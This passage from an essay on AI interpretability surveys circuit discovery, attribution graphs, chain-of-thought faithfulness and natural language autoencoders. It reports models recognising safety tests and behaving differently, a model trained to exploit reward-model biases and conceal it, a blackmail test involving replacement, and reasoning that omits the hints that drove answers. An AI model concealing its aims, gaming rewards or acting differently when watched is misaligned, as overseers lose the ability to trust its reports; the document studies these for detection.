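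Mahale also studied GPT-2 small on the task with two names. He varied seven choices, including how to ablate, how to score a circuit, how to set its size and which prompts to use, and took every option from published software. This gave 15,840 combinations of settings. For 8,279 of them, no circuit met the rule for setting the size. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

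Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, 41.1% of the total, was that the behaviour is widely distributed in the early layers. The second most common, 28.5% of the total, was that it is in a few parts of the late layers. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections found in either one.

Mahale then compared only circuits that had one thing in common:

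| What the two circuits have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| The random selection of prompts | 73.1% |
| The type of ablation | 70.1% |
| The score used to evaluate them | 59.4% |
| Their size | 27.5% |
| Their size, with random circuits instead | 42.3% |

The last two rows show that discovered circuits are more consistent than random ones of the same size, so the search does pick up something about the model. They also show that size accounts for much of the disagreement. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but a third of the circuits had just ten connections. Accuracy on the task rose with size from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits hardly did the task. An analyst who checked accuracy would probably discard them, so the headline figure of 73.2% overstates how much careful analysts would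 disagree. Even so, 27.1% of pairs conflict when the circuits are equally large and the statement names only the layers.

Mahale also compared which prompts the circuits got right. At every size, two circuits tended to have similar accuracy, but they were right on the same prompts barely more often than expected by chance. That fits what Zhang and colleagues found. Circuits can do the task about equally well and still make different mistakes, so at most one of them can be making the same mistakes as the model.

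His study covers one model and one task. He planned to repeat it on Pythia-160m, another small language model, but had not done so when he published in August 2026.

### Circuits with a guarantee

One reply to results like these is to build stability into the search. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an existing search method on 1,000 random subsets of the example prompts and keep only the parts that it selects almost every time. If each example has probability p of being left out, and a part must appear in more than a share τ of the runs, then the circuit stays the same after any r changes to the examples, where

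r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. A change is adding, removing or swapping one example, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. With their usual settings for image networks, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. With larger sets of examples they reached 59.

On the task with two names, the certified circuit needed 13% of GPT-2 small's connections to answer every prompt correctly, while the ordinary method's circuit needed 30%. Smaller circuits are easier to study, and it is useful to know that a result doesn't depend on a few examples. But in Mahale's experiment, the random selection of prompts mattered least. The type of ablation and the score mattered more, and the guarantee does not cover them.

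A stable circuit also doesn't have to be faithful to the network. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the full image network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues present this as a strength. It might be one for classifying images, but it is a problem for explaining the network, because the circuits must give a different answer from the network on at least 87% of those photographs. The test is also lenient. It runs the circuit for crocodiles only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%.

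Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), whose work Anani and colleagues describe, offer a guarantee closer to faithfulness. They prove that a given circuit remains faithful under small changes to the input. So far, such proofs are practical only for small networks and simple images, such as handwritten digits.

### Features in place of heads

Heads and other large components do many unrelated jobs, which limits what a circuit made of them can explain. Single neurons seemed to have the same problem. The most famous example, from an image network, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

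A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes an activation x from the language model and describes it with a long list of features f, nearly all of them zero, from which it then rebuilds the activation:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df

Training adjusts W, b and D to make x̂ close to x, with a penalty for using many features at once. There may be millions of features, but only a few can be active at a time, so each tends to respond to something specific. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "Texas".

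In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Between its attention steps, a transformer has layers of neurons that process each word position separately. Their second network predicts the output of these layers from their input, and replacing the neurons with it produces a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the replacement chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original model predicted correctly, so it doesn't show whether the replacement makes the same mistakes.

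Half is too low for studying a particular answer, so they adapt the replacement to one prompt at a time:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record how much attention each word pays to the others. Hold these amounts fixed.
2. Add a correction at each layer for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The outputs now match exactly.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one, which is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The contributions add up to the later feature's total input.
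4. Delete the features and connections with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and corrections, and about 80% of the behaviour explained.

The result is an attribution graph, a map of the steps from the words in the prompt to one output. It can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand.

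The corrections force the exact match in step 2, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Because the method also holds attention fixed, the graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. When the small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts by directing attention, which their method does not explain.

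### From Dallas to Sacramento

An attribution graph is worth believing when it correctly predicts the result of an intervention. The best-known case is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which applies these graphs to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin".

The model could have reached "Austin" in two ways. It might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin from its training text, or it might first work out which state Dallas is in and then that state's capital. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers tested this by replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones, without changing the prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

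If the model had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, the swap would not have changed its answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model has an internal step for the state and that its answer depends on that step. This is better evidence than matching the model's correct answers would be, because the test required the graph to predict one particular wrong answer. The step may not be the only influence on "Austin", since a direct link from Dallas could also contribute. Across the prompts that Ameisen and colleagues tested in their own study, interventions mostly had the effects that the graphs implied.

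### The pragmatic turn

Graphs like this one cover a single prompt and take a lot of work, and many researchers now doubt that such methods will produce a full understanding of a large model. In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up that goal in favour of what it called pragmatic interpretability. Neel Nanda, who had worked out how a network adds numbers on a circle, explained why in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

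Nanda's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in safety tests because it could detect that they were tests. Researchers recorded its activations on a prompt stating that it was in a test and on another stating that it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference between the two from the model's activations during the safety tests. The model seemed to stop treating them as tests, so the results were informative again. According to Nanda, this work had not drawn on any near-complete understanding of the model.

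His team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They were useful when nobody understood what a model was doing and the team needed ideas. When the team already knew which concept it wanted to detect or change, simpler tools worked better, such as a linear probe, a basic classifier trained on activations. The team's statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real goal and trying the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes.

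Some people think this gives up too much. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the uses of the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to foresee, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work this way. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that methods that improve a measured result will crowd out methods that improve understanding, because understanding doesn't get a score.

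The Sonnet example supports both sides. Subtracting the difference solved a real problem, but it did not show which features of a test had made it recognizable as one. A developer would need to know that to write less obvious tests.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The case for full understanding became stronger in one respect in October 2026, when Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neurons were never as tangled as people thought. In an older image network, hardly any neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them did. Cammarata attributes the earlier confusion to faults in the old design and poor tools rather than to superposition.

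He estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions he examined in Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. If the new figures are correct, researchers can study a network's own neurons and may not need to train a second network to stand in for them. He calls the figures preliminary, and they depend on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) finds it reasonable to assume that at least some of Goodfire's work applies to models whose designs companies keep secret, but adds that outsiders don't know whether it does.

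A circuit can be an incomplete explanation even when each of its parts is understandable. All 26 heads in the published circuit have a recognisable function, but the circuit did not account for most of GPT-2 small's errors.

In their November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate lines of research, each with its own goals and assumptions. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands of how they do it may widen as models grow.

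Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team's main aim used to be a full understanding of how models work. Over the past year, it has shifted to research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Much of this work involves investigating why models took particular actions, such as attacking real computer systems.

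Some of the team's newer tools are much simpler than attribution graphs. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved "lens" in *Circuits Updates*. The lens is a single table of weights per layer that converts an activation into a list of words. In the Dallas example, a good lens would show "Texas" partway through the network. This would show that the model represents the state, but an experiment like the California swap would still be needed to show that the answer depends on it.

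Another reason to look inside models now, according to Lindsey, is that the reasoning they write down may be getting less informative. Reading it is the easiest way to find out how a model reached an answer, but Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out any reasoning.

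## Models' accounts of their own reasons

Tracing a circuit takes hours for a single prompt, whereas asking a language model how it reached an answer takes seconds. The reply is a post-hoc explanation and is usually plausible. Researchers can check whether it is faithful only if they already know the model's reason, because they either traced it or planted it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, using an attribution graph like the one for the Dallas question. For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel computations that together give 95. One is approximate and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits. In it, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

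The last-digit feature also appears in places that don't look like arithmetic. For example, it helps the model predict the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose year of publication is always 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year became 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

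When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph contains no such steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without such guidance.

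So a model can do a task correctly and give a false account of how it did it. The model may have no way of reporting the method it used, so the example doesn't show that it was hiding anything. The example also covers only one kind of task, and the graph captures only part of the computation. The schoolbook account is still a good explanation of why 95 is the correct sum.

The model had given its answer before anyone asked for an explanation. If it had written out the carrying first, those digits would have been part of the input for every later word, and the model could have actually used the schoolbook method to get its answer.

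### Hints and written reasoning

Many recent models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic found that this working is sometimes faithful to what the model computed. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, researchers found internal features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step that also appeared in its written working. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no evidence of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

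Most studies of written reasoning don't look inside the model. They plant a reason instead:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to that answer, check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues of this kind swayed models whose written reasoning never mentioned them (recounted in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

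Young ran a similar test on 12 models with openly available weights, most of them newer. The rate at which they mentioned the hints averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, up from 39% in the earlier study, but the increase is poor evidence of progress because Young's hints were more explicit and he defined a mention more broadly.

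The rates also depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young scored every case in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, and three other models judged the cases where it found none.

| The hint | Mention rate, Claude as judge | Mention rate, phrase search first |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
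| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data labels it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows why the two methods disagree. A model may write that a professor favours B, then present an argument for B that doesn't rely on the professor. The phrase search counts that as a mention, but a judge who looks for dependence on the hint may not.

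Some of the switches may also be chance. When Young only reordered the options, models switched to the designated wrong answer 186 times. With the "you chose this before" hint, they switched 650 times over the same number of runs. If many of those 650 switches were unrelated to the hint, 35.5% underestimates how often models mention a hint that changed their answer.

Readers who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

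All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so his results concern the reasons for mistakes. Models may acknowledge their reasons even less often when their answers are correct. In a study he cites, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, and the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps the model writes less about helpful hints because they give it little to dispute.

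The hints in these studies appear openly in the question, but models that work as agents also pick up information from emails, notes and web pages. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each model was given evidence of the user's leanings, either as a direct summary or as raw material such as a browsing history. This evidence came either in the user's message or through a tool, such as an email search.

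Gema and colleagues set a demanding standard: the reasoning had to state a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference. Every model met this standard less often when the evidence was raw material, and less often when it came through a tool than in the message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, even though the text was identical. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. The study included only cases where the model took no side without the evidence, which makes the evidence a likely cause of the answer but doesn't prove it in each case.

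### Asking for the reason afterwards

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, on which Einstein almost always appears. They then inserted a sentence into the model's written reasoning saying, in effect, that it must leave out Einstein because it hates humans. Across 50 such questions, the expected item was on over 99% of the lists without the inserted sentence. With it, the item was on 8% of the lists from two of the models and 26% of those from the third. Written reasoning therefore affects the answer, at least when it contains an instruction this blunt.

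The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. Qwen3-8B gave the planted reason 1% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 5% and Qwen3-235B 18%. When the planted reason was milder, for example that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name, the rates rose to 14%, 35% and 71%. When the models didn't give the planted reason, they usually gave a respectable but unrelated one, such as a wish to cover more fields.

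These rates are probably a little low, because Hao and colleagues report that they asked about all 30,000 lists, including those that still contained the item and so had no omission to explain. But Qwen3-235B could often report a planted reason when it was presentable, so inability can't fully explain its failure to report the other kind. This failure differs from the one in the addition example, where the model may have been unable to identify its reasons.

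It is harder to say how the strongest closed models compare. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted hints now rarely sway such models, which leaves few cases to score. They quote documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that it had no viable dedicated test of whether written reasoning is faithful.

### Explanations that help predict answers

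Mayne and colleagues proposed testing whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, as it should if it reveals what the model bases its answers on. This test doesn't depend on tricking the model.

They used seven public datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model might read a description of a patient, answer whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a real patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two respects, and predicts what the first model will answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

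NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed a third of the errors, and the score is 33%.

The score ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors. Every model's explanations helped prediction on average. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because models don't always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 36%, even a perfect predictor could have reached only 78%.

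Depending on the model, 5–15% of the explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, but nothing in the explanation suggested that their sex mattered.

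An explanation might also help the predictor simply by pointing out factors that would affect any sensible model's answer. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
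| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than another model's. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. That seems right, but the advantage is small. About nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a second model, which had no access to the first model's workings and was explaining its own answer.

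The test covers yes-or-no questions about tabular data, and its setup gave the models no obvious incentive to mislead. Results varied a lot by subject, from an average of 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas.

An explanation can help someone predict a model's answers without describing how the model produces them. Someone who believed the schoolbook account of Claude's addition would predict that it answers 98 to 39 + 59, and would nearly always be right about such sums, because the schoolbook method and Claude's own method both give correct answers. The two accounts predict different results mainly when something goes wrong. A pupil who forgets to carry makes mistakes only in sums that need a carry, whereas a poor estimate in Claude's approximate computation could make the answer to any sum wrong by ten. The accounts also differ when someone intervenes on the model, since only the traced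 account predicts the effect of swapping the last-digit feature.

A true description of a mechanism can also be useless for prediction. The published circuit for how GPT-2 small chooses between two names gets the main steps right, but nobody could use it to predict most of the model's errors. A predictive explanation may be enough for a doctor who wants to know how a model would treat a slightly older patient, but it is not enough for someone who wants to know whether the model will behave differently in conditions nobody has tried.

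### Turning an activation into text

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that produces an explanation in plain English without asking the model for one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two altered copies of a language model to translate its activations into words and back:

1. Run the original model on some text and record its activation h at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
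2. Give h to the first copy, the verbalizer, in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes a few short paragraphs, z, about what h represents.
3. Give only z to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces a new activation, R(z).
4. Compare R(z) with h. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the difference, and reward the verbalizer for texts that lead to a small one.

Both copies train on the same loss, the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

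L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

To make the loss easier to read, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so a text of a few hundred words preserves most of the variation in the activation but loses 20–40% of it, and the lost part could include whatever determined the answer.

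The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each summary, Claude read a passage up to a certain word and imagined what a model would be thinking about at that point. This step gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to what it learned from the summaries. Paraphrasing the finished texts or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly, so there is little sign of a hidden code.

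The verbalizer first learns from summaries that are another model's guesses about what a model would think. This raises the same problem as the addition example, where Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written. Later training ties the verbalizer's text to the activation, but only as far as the reconstruction score can detect.

### Rabbits, mice and invented details

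In the best-known example, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it writes a second line that ends with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text already mentions a rabbit several times at the line break, before the model writes the second line. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme.

To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a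 cat.

The same text also referred to a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and to someone in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. Such inventions are common. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred in the texts for neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Training did not reduce the overall rate of false claims.

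People can check claims about the prompt by reading it, but claims about what the model is doing with the prompt are much harder to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the company reads the texts for themes instead of single claims and tries to confirm findings by other means.

In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, even before anything in the prompt indicated this. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Because this confirmation didn't depend on the verbalizer, it is some of the best evidence that the texts can point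 to a real cause.

### A planted aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model in which other researchers had planted a hidden aim. Those researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the reward models that companies use to score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. For example, it puts chocolate in recipes because the study claimed that reward models give such recipes higher scores.

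An AI agent had to find the single aim behind these habits. Anthropic reports that it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the verbalizer and no access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time without the verbalizer, even with other interpretability tools such as a sparse autoencoder. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found texts that referred to known biases of reward models.

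The agent still failed more than four times out of five. The result also depended on the layer, since a verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the aim that connected them. An agent that could search the documents from the first stage of training did well without the verbalizer, because a search for "reward model" led almost directly to the Oxford study. The method is therefore most useful where nobody has such documents or knows what to search for.

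### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in invented situations to see whether it will do something harmful. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not resort to blackmail. In one transcript, its written reasoning did not include any suspicion that the situation was a test, but the verbalizer's text for the same transcript included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

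To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random words from each of the model's responses and produced a text for each word. They counted the model as recognising a test if any of the 50 texts referred to one. By this measure, it recognised a test in 16% of responses on a test of destructive actions while coding, on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of conversations with real users. On seven of the 16 tests they examined, the measure exceeded 5% even though the model never wrote that it was in a test.

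Nobody can directly observe whether a model takes a situation to be a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. The measure was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards those for a prompt stating that the model was in a test, and fell when they pushed the other way. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run an analysis. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests.

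The percentages are useful for comparing tests but not as absolute rates. Counting a response if any of 100 texts referred to a test would give higher figures. On the blackmail test, the percentage was lower than the share of responses in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 random words usually didn't come from that passage.

### Identifying a state without describing it

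In October 2026, the philosophers Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score does not test explanations, because a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

They imagine a text with two parts. The first says that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false claim that leads to a similar activation, would hardly change the score. Yet readers take the second part for the model's reason. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first phrase suggests how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

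This is a valid criticism of the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results support it. They deleted single claims from the texts and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the pattern was noisy, and deleting false claims close to the subject did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. We would expect this if closeness to the activation improves the reconstruction and truth helps only indirectly. All of the deleted claims were about the prompt, so the experiment did not test any claim about what the model was doing.

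But the method has support beyond its score. In the rhyme experiment, the edited text predicted a particular change in the model's output, much as the Dallas graph predicted "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows only that the words select a region of activations, and that the steering was the actual test. I think they concede most of what a user of the method needs, because the reconstructor turns a sentence into an intervention that can show the sentence is wrong.

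The rhyme experiment is a weak test of this kind, however, because pushing an activation towards "mouse" might make the model write about mice whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A more direct test is to replace the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it did on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

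A second experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number and gave it a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the verbalizer's text so that even numbers brought a penalty, and used the difference to steer the model at one point in the prompt. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after random steering of the same kind. So the information about the reward affects the choice. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, the steering may work like a new instruction, and the result doesn't settle whether the original state was a belief about the reward. The behaviour is also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente's team could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

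Their objection is strongest for the recognition of tests. A state that registered only artificial wording or a benchmark's format would also be more common in tests and less common after a realistic rewrite. The steering check is somewhat better, because the direction came from a prompt that explicitly said the model was in a test. But when researchers add that direction and the verbalizer's output then mentions a test, the output may only reflect what they added. The drop in the measure after they subtracted the direction is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the state was already there. The measure can't show whether the state changed what the model did.

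Šekrst and Geld want the texts to separate claims that identify a state from claims about its role, and to mark the second kind as hypotheses until an intervention confirms them. They also ask for the error rate on checkable claims, as a minimum for the error rate on claims that nobody can check. They suggest using the existing tools to test a claim about a state's role. A researcher would edit only that claim and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If the activation stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, the researcher would steer the model with the difference and see whether the model behaves as the claim implies.

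Other researchers are trying to make the texts more accurate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, note that two texts can fit different sets of activations and still earn the same reward, because the sets have the same average. They reward the verbalizer for narrowing down the whole set of activations a text could fit. In three families of open models, this slowed the growth of false claims and bad writing during training without making the texts less informative. But a text with no false details can still omit a state's role or get it wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which checks explanations claim by claim, states that a claim can count as faithful by its definition without describing what the model goes on to compute.

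All of these methods need a model that can generate text. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, and a copy of the retinal network could only output a score.

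## Models that detect what experts cannot see

The retinal network gives no reasons for its outputs, so researchers who want to know what it detects have to look for measurable differences between men's and women's eyes. They have found several, but not enough to explain the network's accuracy.

### Sex in a photograph of the retina

Poplin and colleagues were mainly looking for signs of heart disease, but their networks also predicted sex, among other things. They trained on about 1.8 million photographs and tested on two groups of patients they had held back. One group came from UK Biobank, a British research study with mostly white participants. The other came from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, whose patients were mostly Hispanic and whose clinics used several kinds of camera. The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. This means that,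 given a man and a woman, it rated the man as more likely to be male about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Networks have done worse on other patients. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021), a network reached an AUC of 0.80 on a varied group of eye patients. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) labelled 86.5% of UK Biobank photographs correctly, but only 78.6% of photographs from elsewhere. It got 69.4% right when the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision, was diseased. That network may rely on the fovea, or it may just do badly on diseased eyes.

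Poplin and colleagues got their first clue about the network's reasons from heatmaps. For each variable the network predicted, three eye doctors marked which parts of the eye were highlighted in 100 maps, without knowing what the maps were meant to explain. For sex, they agreed that the optic disc was highlighted in 78% of the maps and blood vessels in 71%. But a highlighted disc could mean that the network responds to the disc's size, colour or edge, or to something just outside it.

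### Fourteen guesses and 500 photographs

Delavari and colleagues used such pictures only as a source of guesses, which they then tested without the network:

1. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.73 on new photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on new ones from a public collection.
2. They studied saliency maps, and also photographs that a program had altered to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and the optic disc became sharper.
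3. They turned these impressions into 14 hypotheses about measurable properties, such as "men's vessels have more branches".
4. They measured the properties in 100 photographs that the network had never seen. Nine of the 14 differed between men and women as predicted.
5. They measured those nine again in 400 further photographs and corrected for the number of tests. Five still differed.

The saliency maps combined GradCAM with guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change when the network's weights are random. That would be a serious problem if the maps were the evidence, but they were used only to find something worth measuring.

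The five confirmed differences are below. The last two columns give the gap between men's and women's averages, divided by the typical spread within each sex.

| Property | Men (400 photographs) | Women (400 photographs) | Gap in the first 100 | Gap in the next 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the vessel network | 349 | 333 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Branches in the vessel network | 351 | 335 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
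| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Total vessel length | 11,381 | 11,148 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Share of the upper outer quarter covered by vessels | 14.2% | 13.9% | 0.61 | 0.19 |

Every gap shrank in the larger set. Some shrinkage is normal, because a property is more likely to pass in a small sample if chance exaggerates its gap. The gap for one hypothesis, about the size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea, fell from 0.55 in the first 100 photographs to 0.02 in the larger set, so anyone who had stopped after the first 100 would have reported it as a discovery.

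The results for vessel length and coverage are fragile. They only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and the 400 photographs came from 297 patients, so some people had both eyes photographed. Treating one person's two eyes as independent evidence makes a chance result more likely to appear significant.

### How much the five features account for

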